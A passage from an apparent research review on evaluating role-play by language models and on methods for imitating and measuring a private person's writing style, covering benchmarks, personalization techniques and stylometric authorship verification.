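Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the character's name with a placeholder in the prompt and restored it before scoring. On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average for character consistency fell from 2.88 to 2.79. The drop for Gemini 2.0 Flash was not statistically significant, and Llama 3.1 405B's score did not drop. On a second benchmark, a model judge more often preferred answers written with the name. Peng and Chen conclude that names carry useful information, which seems right,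 but the CharacterEval effect is small. The test may also understate the effect, because other details can still identify the character. Their example hides the character's name but still lists Ron and Hermione as friends.

Inventing the characters removes the problem more thoroughly. For the benchmark RPEval, described in *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 3,125 character descriptions, then invited the public to answer questions as those characters. The majority's answers became the expected ones. On yes-or-no questions about decisions and morals, GPT-4o matched them 71.4% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 73.9%. Unlike RoleBench, RPEval therefore uses people's answers as its reference. But those people were guessing from the same descriptions as the model, so the score is closer to a measure of believability than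 of fidelity. The researchers also discarded questions on which fewer than 70% of voters agreed, which makes the answer key cleaner but removes the cases where a character might do something that most people wouldn't expect.

### Characters who know too much

RPEval also tests whether a model playing a character reveals knowledge the character couldn't have. One prompt describes Ilya Petrov, an Orthodox monk in Russia in the year 1125, and a visitor asks him who directed the film *Inception*. Playing the monk, GPT-4o said that this was far beyond his time but then named Christopher Nolan. GPT-4o passed only 5.8% of such tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 59.8%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a far smaller model, passed 48.1%. The benchmark has only 241 of these scenarios, compared with 6,079 on decisions and morals, yet both categories count equally in its average.

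*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined this failure in more detail and with newer models, using 40 real and fictional characters from five regions. The model first answers, in character, whether it knows of something the character could not know, such as a modern invention or a figure from another fictional world. In a separate conversation, it gets a factual multiple-choice question about the same thing, and the correct choice is the option to decline.

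| Model | Denies knowing of it | Declines the factual question | Denies knowing, then answers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |

The models usually acknowledged the limit but did not keep to it. To check that the correct answers weren't guesses, Han and colleagues took the cases in which a model had denied knowing a figure from another world but had still chosen the true answer. They then had the model play that figure and asked it again. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 510 of 519 cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 388.

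The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, since models have had much practice choosing the true option in quizzes. But RPEval found the same behaviour in free text, at least for GPT-4o. The rate of answering anyway was higher for characters from English-speaking countries (50.2%) and Spain (58.5%) than for those from Korea (38.9%) or Indonesia (39.7%). Han and colleagues suggest that knowledge about well-documented characters is harder to suppress.

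### Scores for models of 2026

CoSER's test is still in use, which allows some comparison over time. GPT-4o scored 59.95 in the original paper. *MemRole* (2026) reports averages of 62.10 for Claude Opus 4.6, 61.92 for Gemini 3 Pro and 60.41 for GPT-5.4. The developers of all three models have since released stronger ones. These scores suggest that models have barely improved at role play, while they have improved far more at nearly everything else.

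CoSER scores from different papers should not be combined into one ranking, because the same model can score differently in each. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) also ran CoSER's test with GPT-4o as the judge, and GPT-4o itself scored 54.8. That differs from its original result by five points, more than twice the gap between that original result and Claude Opus 4.6's. The later paper used conversations of 30 turns, which may account for some of the difference.

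*TRACE Bench* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is the most carefully controlled of the newer benchmarks. It covers 26 models and 200 cases. For each case, a program turns the written role profile into a fixed checklist, with 5,498 items across all cases. A second model plays the user and steers the conversation towards items that have not come up yet, without revealing that it is a test. Each mark comes with the lines that justify it. When the team applied such checklists to conversations from an earlier benchmark based on free chat, only 73.74% of the key points in the profiles had come up, while their own method covered 99.91%. A judge who gives a free conversation an overall score may therefore be marking qualities that the conversation never tested. But *TRACE Bench* measures only how well a model follows the profile, so a model can earn full marks even when the character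 has no existing speech to imitate.

### Why private individuals are different

Peng and Chen argue that skill at playing famous characters may not carry over to lesser-known people, because the model has no prior knowledge of them. RoleLLaMA's results on unseen roles support this for facts, but less so for manner of speech, which transferred fairly well. Hiding characters' names also changed the CharacterEval scores very little. Evidently, a model can imitate a character to some extent from a good description alone.

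A private person's style is harder to describe than a scripted character's. RoleLLM selected characters who are recognisable from their words, and scriptwriters work to make them so. Bridget has no catchphrase, and a short list of traits would leave out the small habits that distinguish her messages, such as writing "il" for "I'll" and omitting apostrophes. She probably also writes differently to her manager and to her sister. A system has to learn these habits and differences from samples of her writing, and there may not be many samples for each relationship.

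Exaggeration is also a more serious fault in a copy of a private person than in a copy of a fictional character. *CoSER* found that in scenes with Cersei Lannister, the queen from *A Song of Ice and Fire*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave her stock arrogance where the book has suppressed anger. Many readers would still recognise her. If a copy of Bridget called everything a racket, a judge who rewards distinctive speech might approve, but people who know her would not.

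Limits on knowledge are also harder to set. The date alone rules out a monk in 1125 having heard of *Inception*, but Bridget may have seen the film twice and forgotten who directed it, and her messages are unlikely to mention this. The model has little information about her but as much as ever about films, medicine and law, and no rule based on her date of birth could determine which of those facts it should leave out.

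## Methods for learning a person's style from past writing and behaviour

Methods for learning from a private person's writing and behaviour differ mainly in where they store what they learn. Some keep it in the prompt, as raw text or as a description. Others put it in the model's parameters or in a correction that a program adds while the model runs.

Some invented messages from Bridget, the veterinary nurse, will show what three of the methods pick up and miss:

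- to a colleague: "cant fri, mums scan. il do the 20 tho"
- to the same colleague: "il do the spaniel if u do the parrot"
- to her sister: "shes fine dont fuss. ring u after tea x"
- to Helen, her manager: "Hi Helen, can I swap Thurs for Sat? Happy to do the late. Bridget"

Bridget includes a kiss only in messages to her sister, and uses capitals and a signature only in messages to Helen. The task is to answer a new text from her sister, who asks whether Bridget can take their mother to her next scan on Tuesday.

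### Learning from fewer than ten texts

The simplest method is to prompt the model with examples of the person's past responses. The builder pairs each response with its original task and adds the new task at the end.

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, tested how closely a language model can imitate a writer's style from examples. They used seven texts each from ten students, who had written emails and essays, and from ten journalists. GPT-4o read five of an author's texts and chose which of two new ones was closer in style. When it compared Claude 3 Sonnet's output with the student's real text, it chose Claude's 0.5% of the time if Claude had been given no examples and 43.5% of the time if it had. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4o had no preference for the real author.

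DITTO uses a similar number of texts to train a model. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune an open model briefly on the person's texts.
2. Have the model write several attempts at the same tasks.
3. Pair the attempts with the person's texts, and mark the person's text as the better one in each pair.
4. Train on the pairs, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

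For each pair, the training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(α · [log(π(b)/π₀(b)) − log(π(w)/π₀(w))])

Here b is the better text and w the worse one. π is the probability the current model assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability the model from step 1 assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls when the person's text becomes more probable relative to the model's own attempt, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of the person's text. About 70% of the pairs compare the person's text with a current attempt, 20% compare it with an attempt from an earlier round, and the remaining 10% rank a later attempt above an earlier one. Training produces a LoRA adapter that writes in the new style without any examples in the prompt.

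With GPT-4 as judge, DITTO won 71.7% of its comparisons with other methods on the students' texts. Fine-tuning alone won 56.8%, and the same 7-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt won 46.9%. Using three texts instead of one improved the win rate by 11.9%, and using seven improved it by 15.4%, so most of the gain came from the first three texts.

The researchers also asked 16 people to supply four sample emails each and then to choose between outputs for new emails.

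| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the person's examples | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with instructions the person wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with neither | 27.3% |

Many of the participants were doctoral students who knew how to prompt a model, yet the instructions they wrote did slightly worse than their examples. But the participants chose the email they preferred, which may not be the one they would have written.

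Cho and colleagues adapted DITTO's idea to work without training. Their method, TICL, sets aside one of the person's texts and has the model attempt the same task using the others as examples. The model then compares its attempt with the real text and explains how the styles differ. Unless the attempt was good enough, TICL adds it to the prompt as a bad example, with the explanation. After four passes through the texts, TICL keeps the version of the prompt that did best on texts held back for checking.

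The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's output to the student's real text.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 21.0% | 43.5% |
| Examples, with reasoning about the style first | 12.0% | 44.0% |
| Automatic rewriting of a general instruction | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TICL | 31.0% | 54.5% |

The explanations account for about three quarters of TICL's gain over plain examples. The rewritten instructions gave sensible advice, such as using simple sentences and rhetorical devices, but they did not work as well as writing samples.

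Claude can't write more like the students than they do themselves, so the score of 54.5% probably reflects a judge that favours texts with many typical features, while a real text may contain few. The researchers also chose the authors whom the judge identified most reliably, so the results may not hold for people whose style varies more. TICL beat DITTO in 76.6% of comparisons on average, but DITTO was running on a much smaller model. Even with ordinary examples, Claude beat DITTO 74.0% of the time on the students' texts, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether prompting is better than training.

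### Retrieval from a longer history

People with years of messages have far more than seven samples, and a retrieval system can select among them. The standard test is *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), which has seven tasks. Some involve predicting a user's tastes, such as their film tags or product ratings. Others involve writing in the user's style, such as a headline, the title of a scholarly paper or a reworded tweet. The email task is the closest to private correspondence, but most studies leave it out because its data are not public.

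A retrieval-based system stores the user's whole history. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (2024) divides the use of this history into three steps: turning the new task into a search query, retrieving the most relevant past items, and combining them with the task in a prompt.

For the text from Bridget's sister, a search for "mum" and "scan" would find the message to the colleague. The model might then write "cant tues. il do fri tho". That reply has Bridget's spelling, but it lacks the kiss and copies its refusal from an old message about something else. The message to her sister would have been a better guide to the tone, but it doesn't mention a scan.

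LaMP is still in use. *Less Is Personal* (2026) presents a method that learns to select small sets of a user's records, and tests it on six LaMP tasks with Qwen3.5-9B. Salemi and Zamani (2025) extended the approach to long answers in *LaMP-QA* and found that personal context improved results by up to 39%.

### An adapter for each user

Retrieval uses only a few of a user's past items at a time. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead trained a separate LoRA adapter on each user's full history, a method they call OPPU. They first taught Llama 2 7B the task with other users' data, then trained only the adapter, which has well under 1% as many parameters as the model. To write as a user, a program loads that user's adapter.

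They compared this method with both retrieval and a written profile, using the 100 users with the longest histories. The scores are Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Personal data | Tweets | Paper titles | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 41.5 | 16.7 |
| Past items chosen at random | 47.4 | 41.8 | 16.8 |
| One retrieved item | 52.1 | 44.5 | 17.2 |
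| Written profile | 50.1 | 42.9 | 16.8 |
| Adapter | 48.3 | 44.2 | 17.1 |
| Adapter and one retrieved item | 53.3 | 45.7 | 17.5 |

Randomly chosen tweets reflect a user's style as well as relevant ones do, but including them did not improve the score. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore seems to come from finding similar content. Because Rouge-L can't separate similarity in style from similarity in content, LaMP is weaker evidence about style than its task descriptions suggest.

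Tan and colleagues also removed the relevant part of each history, leaving the 100 items least similar to the query. For paper titles, the retrieval score dropped from 44.5 to 41.7, almost the score without personal data, while the adapter score dropped only from 44.2 to 43.7. This suggests that the adapter learns something general about the user. But on tweets, retrieval still scored higher with the irrelevant history, by 49.5 to 48.2.

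### Steering the model's activations

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Steering changes the activations while the model writes, without changing its parameters. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes StyleVector, a method that uses steering to imitate a person's style.

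For each past task, a general model first writes a neutral answer. A program then runs the user's text and the neutral one through the model that will do the imitating, and records the activation at the last token of each. The style vector is the average difference over all n past texts:

s = (1/n) · Σ (activation for the user's text − activation for the neutral text)

As the model writes, the program adds a multiple of the vector s to the activation of each new token at one middle or later layer. It stores only this vector for each user.

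For Bridget's four messages, the difference would point roughly towards short, lower-case sentences without apostrophes. The reply to her sister might be "yeh il take her tues". It sounds like her without copying an old refusal, but it probably lacks a kiss, because only one of the four messages has one. The same vector would make her messages to Helen too casual. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector may blur different registers. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) divides a user's texts into clusters and computes a vector for each, which would help Bridget if the clusters happened to separate her family messages from her work messages.

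Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on Llama 2 7B. The first three rows give Rouge-L scores out of 100, with the score without personal data in brackets. The costs are for writing news headlines.

| | Retrieval | Adapter | Style vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (25.1) | 25.7 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| Paper titles (10.9) | 9.2 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| News headlines (4.0) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Preparation per user | 1.2 s | 123 s | 22 s |
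| Time per headline | 12.5 s | 25.5 s | 10.3 s |
| Storage per user | 0.83 MB | 17 MB | 0.01 MB |

In this study adapters made the tweets worse, whereas Tan and colleagues found a small improvement. One likely reason is that Tan and colleagues had more data per user. Their users had 121 tweets on average, while *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) puts the average history for LaMP's tweet task at about 16. Tan and colleagues' model had also learned the task before it saw the target user's data, which probably explains why all their scores are much higher.

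One weakness of the style vector is that it measures the difference between a person and a chatbot, and almost everyone shares some of that difference. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could reliably distinguish users' texts from the neutral ones at every layer, but this does not show that it could distinguish one user from another. Steering with a different user's vector would be a useful control. If the scores hardly changed, the vector would contain little that is specific to the user. DITTO and TICL also learn from the contrast with a model's output, so part of their success may come from making the model sound less like a chatbot. Cho and colleagues found that TICL made GPT-4o use "additionally" and "therefore" less often and "honestly" more often.

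### Writing a profile in words

A model can also read the person's history and write a description of them, which a program then adds to every prompt. The description is short, and the person can read and correct it. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, written profiles helped with tweets and slightly with titles, but they increased the average error on product ratings from 0.22 to 0.32 stars.

*PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) builds a more structured profile from data on more than 8,500 people in a health survey. Separate templates turn demographic, behavioural and psychological data into text, so a high anxiety score might become a sentence about worrying before medical procedures. The program combines the three parts to create a digital twin and updates the profile as the person answers questions. If someone who denied smoking later mentions an occasional cigarette, the program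 gives the new statement precedence and labels the old one "possible past data".

The researchers tested eight conditions, which differed in whether the prompt contained the profile and how many of the person's four real written answers it included. They report fidelity similar to that of the "oracle" conditions, in which the model sees all four answers. They measured fidelity by comparing the meanings of the generated and real answers, so the model could score well without sounding like the person.

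A profile of someone's behaviour in one area may reveal little about their behaviour in another. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write profiles from film reviews and shopping histories, then used them to simulate how demographic groups answer surveys. They measured error as half the sum of the differences between the real and simulated shares for each answer. On the General Social Survey, a large American survey, the error was 0.163 with shopping profiles and 0.169 with film profiles. Giving the model a single demographic fact, such as the group's age range, gave a lower error of 0.151. Many of the profiles were in the wrong demographic group, and accuracy improved considerably when the researchers corrected this. The study measured groups, so the profiles may still have described some individuals well.

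### Learning from corrections to drafts

People often correct a writing assistant's drafts, and each correction shows what the assistant got wrong. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduce PRELUDE, a general framework for learning from these edits, and CIPHER, an algorithm for it. After a substantial edit, CIPHER has a language model write a short description of the preference that would explain the edit. It stores the description with a numerical representation of the context. For the next draft, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar contexts, has the model merge them, and adds the result to the prompt.

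Suppose the assistant drafts "Hi! Yes, of course I can take Mum on Tuesday. Speak soon!" and Bridget changes it to "yeh il take her. ring u after x". CIPHER might store the description "brief and casual, no greeting, ends with a kiss". The next draft to her sister might read "Yeah, I'll do it. Call you later x". CIPHER has learned to end with a kiss, and it can store a separate description for messages to Helen. But it still puts the apostrophe in "I'll" because the description doesn't mention Bridget's spelling.

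In the main experiment, GPT-4 played a user who edited 200 drafts according to hidden preferences that depended on the kind of document. The measure of editing in the email task is the total number of tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Method | Total editing cost |
|---|---|
| No learning | 31,103 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt | 30,949 |
| One general preference, inferred early on | 24,562 |
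| CIPHER | 8,391 |
| The true preferences, given to the model | 1,851 |

The experiment's design favours CIPHER, because the simulated user's preferences were themselves short descriptions such as "informal, conversational, short, no closing". A real person's habits may be much harder to put into words. The researchers also ran a small check with seven people on a different task, summarising documents. In 11 of 15 cases, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to that of the best competing method.

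### Cost, privacy and drift

A builder with only a handful of texts can use examples, TICL or DITTO. An adapter benefits from hundreds of texts, and CIPHER can start with none if the user will correct drafts. Adapters and style vectors need access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't give for their strongest systems. TICL avoids this problem, but its long prompts make each reply more expensive. The prompts also don't transfer well between models, so a builder who changes models may have to develop new ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 31.0% to 18.3% when it used the prompt developed with Claude.

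If the model runs on someone else's servers, prompting and retrieval send private messages there with every request. With an adapter, the messages can stay on the owner's computer if the owner also trains and runs the adapter there. The adapter still contains information about the person, and Tan and colleagues warn that a personalised model might reveal private details. Information is also harder to remove from an adapter. Bridget could delete the message about her mother's scan from a searchable store in seconds, but an adapter would need retraining without it.

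A searchable store can include a new message immediately, but the search will keep returning old ones unless someone removes them or it favours recent items. An adapter has to be retrained to include new messages, and a style vector computed from the whole history gives a message from ten years ago as much weight as one from yesterday. Tan and colleagues note that people's interests change and may conflict over time, which their method does not address.

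### General user models from computer use

Some systems observe almost everything a person does on a computer, not just what they write. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called a general user model, or GUM. A vision model transcribes screenshots, and a privacy check blocks material that the user would probably not want recorded. A language model then writes statements about the user, each with a confidence rating. The program searches for related earlier statements and has the model revise them. In one case, "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" became "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" after a message on the same subject, and the confidence rose from 6 to 10.

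Each statement also has a decay score, so that "is eating ice cream" can expire sooner than "is a PhD student". The paper's example gives lasting facts a score of 1.0, but this is inconsistent with its formula, which multiplies a statement's relevance by exp(−2 × score × age in days) and would reduce such a fact's relevance by 86% in a day.

The researchers built the GUM to help an assistant make useful suggestions, not to write as the user. Its statements about the user could supply a digital twin with personal knowledge, but they contain little about style.

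For the main accuracy test, 18 people each gave the system 200 emails and judged some of its statements. They rated 76% as correct, about the same as for a version that never looked up or revised earlier statements (74%). The full system's confidence ratings had a Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version without retrieval. However, giving every statement a 76% chance of being true would score about 0.18, which is only slightly worse than the full system. All the statements with the highest confidence were correct.

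One participant's GUM wrongly inferred from a phishing email that the participant was interested in its subject. Participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations, and one was surprised to see friends mentioned by name.

Later systems give users more control. *Deep Personalization* (2026) records whether the user accepted, dismissed or ignored each suggestion. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) applies the GUM design to users' exported chatbot conversations and shows the users what the system has inferred.

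### Observing people and asking them

A model that learns from someone's behaviour has to guess the reasons for it. From one participant's food-delivery emails, the GUM inferred that the person valued convenience and would pay for it. That may be right, but the person could also have had a broken oven, and asking them would have settled it. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) tries to infer the motivations behind what people do and compares its results with those of GUMs. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) combines observation with questions: participants gave some background about themselves, let the system take screenshots for seven days, and then rated and edited the goals it had inferred.

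Asking people about themselves works less well for style than for attitudes. Few people could list their own punctuation habits, and participants in the DITTO study did better by supplying examples than by writing instructions. For attitudes, Lee and colleagues found that profiles written from people's answers to part of a survey predicted their remaining answers better as more answers were included, while shopping and film histories rarely improved on basic demographic information.

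People who answer questions can decide what to leave out. They have less control over what a screen recorder captures, which includes messages from friends who never agreed to take part.

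## Measuring imitated style with stylometry

The builder of a simulacrum needs a way to check that the output matches the target person's style. RoleLLM's word-overlap measure is unsuitable because it mixes style with content. Stylometry measures habits that people keep whatever the subject, such as how often they use "but" and "of", where they put commas and how long their sentences are.

Counting capitals and apostrophes is enough to separate one of the three imitations of Bridget's message about the leaving drinks from the other two. Her own message contains neither, and nor does the imitation that got both her decisions wrong. The other two each have four capitals and two or three apostrophes, but word overlap had ranked one of them first.

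### Attribution and verification

Authorship attribution chooses a text's author from a list of candidates, while authorship verification decides whether two texts have the same author. An imitation passes an attribution test if the program picks the target, and a verification test if the program accepts the text as the target's own. It can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model imitating Bridget drops apostrophes as she does but otherwise writes like a chatbot. Bridget may still be the best match on a list that includes her colleagues, although a good verifier would not accept the text as hers.

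The simpler methods compare counted features. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) uses one that looks for nine-character strings that two sets of texts share. Two emails about hospital scans will share some strings just because of their topic, so a program first masks the content words. In "I'll take Mum on Tuesday", it keeps "I'll" and "on", replaces "take" with a verb label, and replaces "Mum" and "Tuesday" with noun labels.

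### Style embeddings and the same-author threshold

Style embeddings are meant to be similar when two texts have the same author, whereas Smallville's embeddings were similar when two texts had similar meanings. Many studies of imitation compute style embeddings with a neural network called LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations). According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), one common version was trained on over 300 million comments by a million Reddit users. Training makes the embeddings of one person's comments more similar and those of different people's comments less similar, without specifying which features the network should use.

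Cosine distance, the usual measure of how far apart two embeddings are, is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A verifier also needs a threshold below which two texts count as the work of one author. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set theirs with real reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers. The average LUAR distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people, and a threshold of 0.2648 separated the two groups best. The groups overlap, so some verdicts are wrong. The AUC, which is the chance that a random same-author pair is closer than a random different-author pair, was about 96%, compared with 50% for guessing.

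These reviews were about 700 words long, the length of nearly 80 of Bridget's messages. Length affects the results. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found an AUC of 0.76 for single blog posts and 0.96 for sets of five.

LUAR can also respond to topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that features that stay constant across an author's texts may not all be stylistic. For example, if someone always posts about parrots, that topic helps to identify them.

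### Emails, news, forums and blogs

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations of 400 people: 150 writers of work emails, 50 journalists, 100 forum users and 100 bloggers. GPT-4.1 summarised the content of a real text. Another model then used the summary and five samples of the author's other writing to write a new text in the same style. As a control, four of the six models also wrote from the summary alone.

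The table averages the results for those four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B). The attribution columns show how often the program ranked the target among the five most likely authors.

| Genre | Verification, no examples | Verification, five examples | Attribution, no examples | Attribution, five examples | Attribution, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 96% | 86% | 90% | 95% |
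| Email | 85% | 96% | 28% | 60% | 80% |
| Forums | 53% | 61% | 19% | 30% | 90% |
| Blogs | 9% | 19% | 18% | 40% | 96% |

The verifiers accepted 85% of the emails and 94% of the news articles written by a model that had read none of the author's writing and so couldn't imitate their style. The 96% for email is therefore not evidence of near-perfect imitation. The verifiers compared each generated text with the original whose summary the model had been given, so the two had the same content by design, and this shared content may explain some of the acceptances. The verifiers' 88 to 91% accuracy on human texts doesn't rule this out, because topic usually helps to tell real authors apart too.

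Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate personal style in structured genres but struggle with informal ones. The gains from the examples support this less strongly. Verification rose by 11 points for email and 10 for blogs, although email had only 15 points left to gain. Attribution is better evidence for email, as it rose from 28% to 60%.

Blog imitations did better than forum imitations at attribution and much worse at verification. Many blog imitations were evidently closer to their target's writing than to that of most other bloggers, but not close enough to pass as the target's own.

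Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text lowered verification, at least for email, where it fell from 95% to 81% in a follow-up with three models.

### Why verifiers reject most imitations

Zeng and Nini removed the advantage of shared content. In each genre they took one text by someone else and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of every target, so the content was never the target's own. The texts came from collections of work emails by 76 people, text messages and chats by 46 people, and tweets by 60 people. Six verifiers, including LUAR, scored the results, and the researchers converted each score into a log-likelihood ratio:

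log [ P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors) ]

A positive value supports the claim that the target wrote the text, but the great majority were negative. The verifiers rejected tweets most firmly and emails least firmly. The four prompting methods ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model voted on its own plans and drafts, and none was consistently best.

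Some verifiers rejected the imitations more reliably than real texts by someone other than the target. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for these real texts. Zeng and Nini trace this partly to vocabulary. People reuse their favourite phrases, but GPT-4o's texts contained a wider range of words and less repetition than the targets' own. The study doesn't cover some texting habits, because the researchers had removed emoji and shortened stretched words such as "sooo".

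Sawant measured how far imitations are from human writing in general. Qwen 3 32B, an open model, wrote posts in the style of 50 bloggers, and LUAR compared them in sets of five. The table shows cosine similarity, which is one minus the distance.

| Texts compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Imitations of the same blogger | 0.93 |
| Imitations of two different bloggers | 0.86 |
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.76 |
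| Real posts by two different bloggers | 0.63 |
| Imitations and real posts by their target | 0.48 to 0.51 |

The imitations were further from their targets than two random bloggers are from each other. They still differed depending on whom the model was imitating, and LUAR could match imitations of the same person with an AUC of 0.92. In the report's terms, they had some individuation but little fidelity. This would explain how Wang and colleagues' blog imitations could do fairly well at attribution but fail verification.

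A low LUAR score may therefore mean that the text lacks Bridget's habits, or that it has many of them along with the habits of a chatbot. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR scores partly reflect whether a machine wrote the text.

### Copying mistaken for style

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in December 2025 and January 2026. They chose the 100 Amazon reviewers whose writing was most consistent. They gave each model three of a reviewer's texts and asked it to review a different kind of product, using either a simple prompt or a longer one that told it not to copy sentences or phrases. They counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR distance from the reviewer's texts was below 0.2648.

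| Source | Mean distance | Success rate | Exact sentence matches, simple prompt | Exact sentence matches, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.458 | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| The reviewers' own texts | 0.131 | – | 58 | – |

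The paper reports a mean of 0.435 for GPT 5.2 Pro, but the model's means for the two prompts, 0.4661 and 0.4505, average 0.458. This places it behind GPT 5.2 rather than ahead of it. The discrepancy does not affect the success rates.

Gemini's lead is less impressive than it looks because it had copied whole sentences from the examples, such as "I shop on Amazon for everything and think they are great". It changed others slightly. One reviewer had written that convincing Fitbit to implement something was the hard part, and Gemini replaced the company's name with "the developers". The researchers measured such reuse with the Jaccard score, the number of three-word sequences two sentences share divided by the number of distinct sequences across the two. The two Fitbit sentences share 5 out of 10, a score of 0.5. Averaged over reviewers, the highest score between Gemini's text and the examples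 was above 0.9, compared with 0.33 between two sets of a reviewer's own texts.

Some repetition is part of a person's style, as the reviewers' 58 exact matches show. Most of the models repeated the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did, which agrees with Zeng and Nini's finding about vocabulary. Gemini repeated them more than ten times as often as the reviewers did. Nobody knows how many of its texts would have passed without the copied sentences, so the 32.5% can't count as a measure of style transfer.

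The test was generous in two other ways. Five of the six models imitated consistent writers more easily, so results for typical people would probably be worse. The researchers also set the threshold using all the reviewers, not just the consistent ones. An imitation at a distance of 0.26 passes, although it is twice as far from the examples as the reviewer's own texts usually are from one another.

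*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) contains a similar warning. In its test on Reddit comments with a Llama model, the method with the highest LUAR score, 0.85, also had the highest word overlap, 0.59. The other methods had LUAR scores between 0.62 and 0.66 and overlaps of at most 0.11. A LUAR score should therefore always come with a check for copied text.

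Verifiers are also less reliable against software built specifically to deceive them, as earlier work that Gupta and Ishihara review has shown.

### Specifying style as rates

*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the stylistic features themselves. It draws on sociolinguistics, the study of language in social life, which treats a persona as something that emerges from repeated choices of expression. Its eight personas are invented customers for testing customer-service software. The prompt sets levels from none to high for features such as hedging, politeness, questions, filler words and capitals, rather than calling a customer anxious and apologetic. A program can then count these features to check whether the model complied.

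The two reported scores are distinguishability and adherence. Distinguishability is the AUC for using short strings of characters to tell whether two conversations involve the same customer. Adherence is the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the specified levels of traits such as hedging and their observed rates. It is 1 if customers who should hedge more always do, and 0 if there is no relationship.

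| Model | Distinguishability, ordinary description | Distinguishability, specified rates | Adherence, ordinary description | Adherence, specified rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

The specified rates produced only part of the improvement. The new prompt also contained rules against the model's usual assistant manner, and without them GPT-5 mini kept about 70% of its gain in adherence but only a third of its gain in distinguishability. The Gemini models, which had no writing samples to copy here, hardly responded to the specified rates. This is a reason for more caution about Gemini 3 Pro's success with the reviewers, though the models and the task were different.

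For a real person, the rates could come from their messages. A program could count Bridget's missing apostrophes, and count her kisses separately for each recipient because she writes differently to her sister and her manager. But matching the rates is not enough, because Konnelly and colleagues found that models met their targets mechanically, with an "um" at the start of a sentence or the same effusive thanks each time.

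Zeng and Nini recount a murder case in which a human imitator showed the same weakness. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists saw that his had a different function in the sentence, a difference that simply counting semicolons would not have revealed.

### Language models as judges of style

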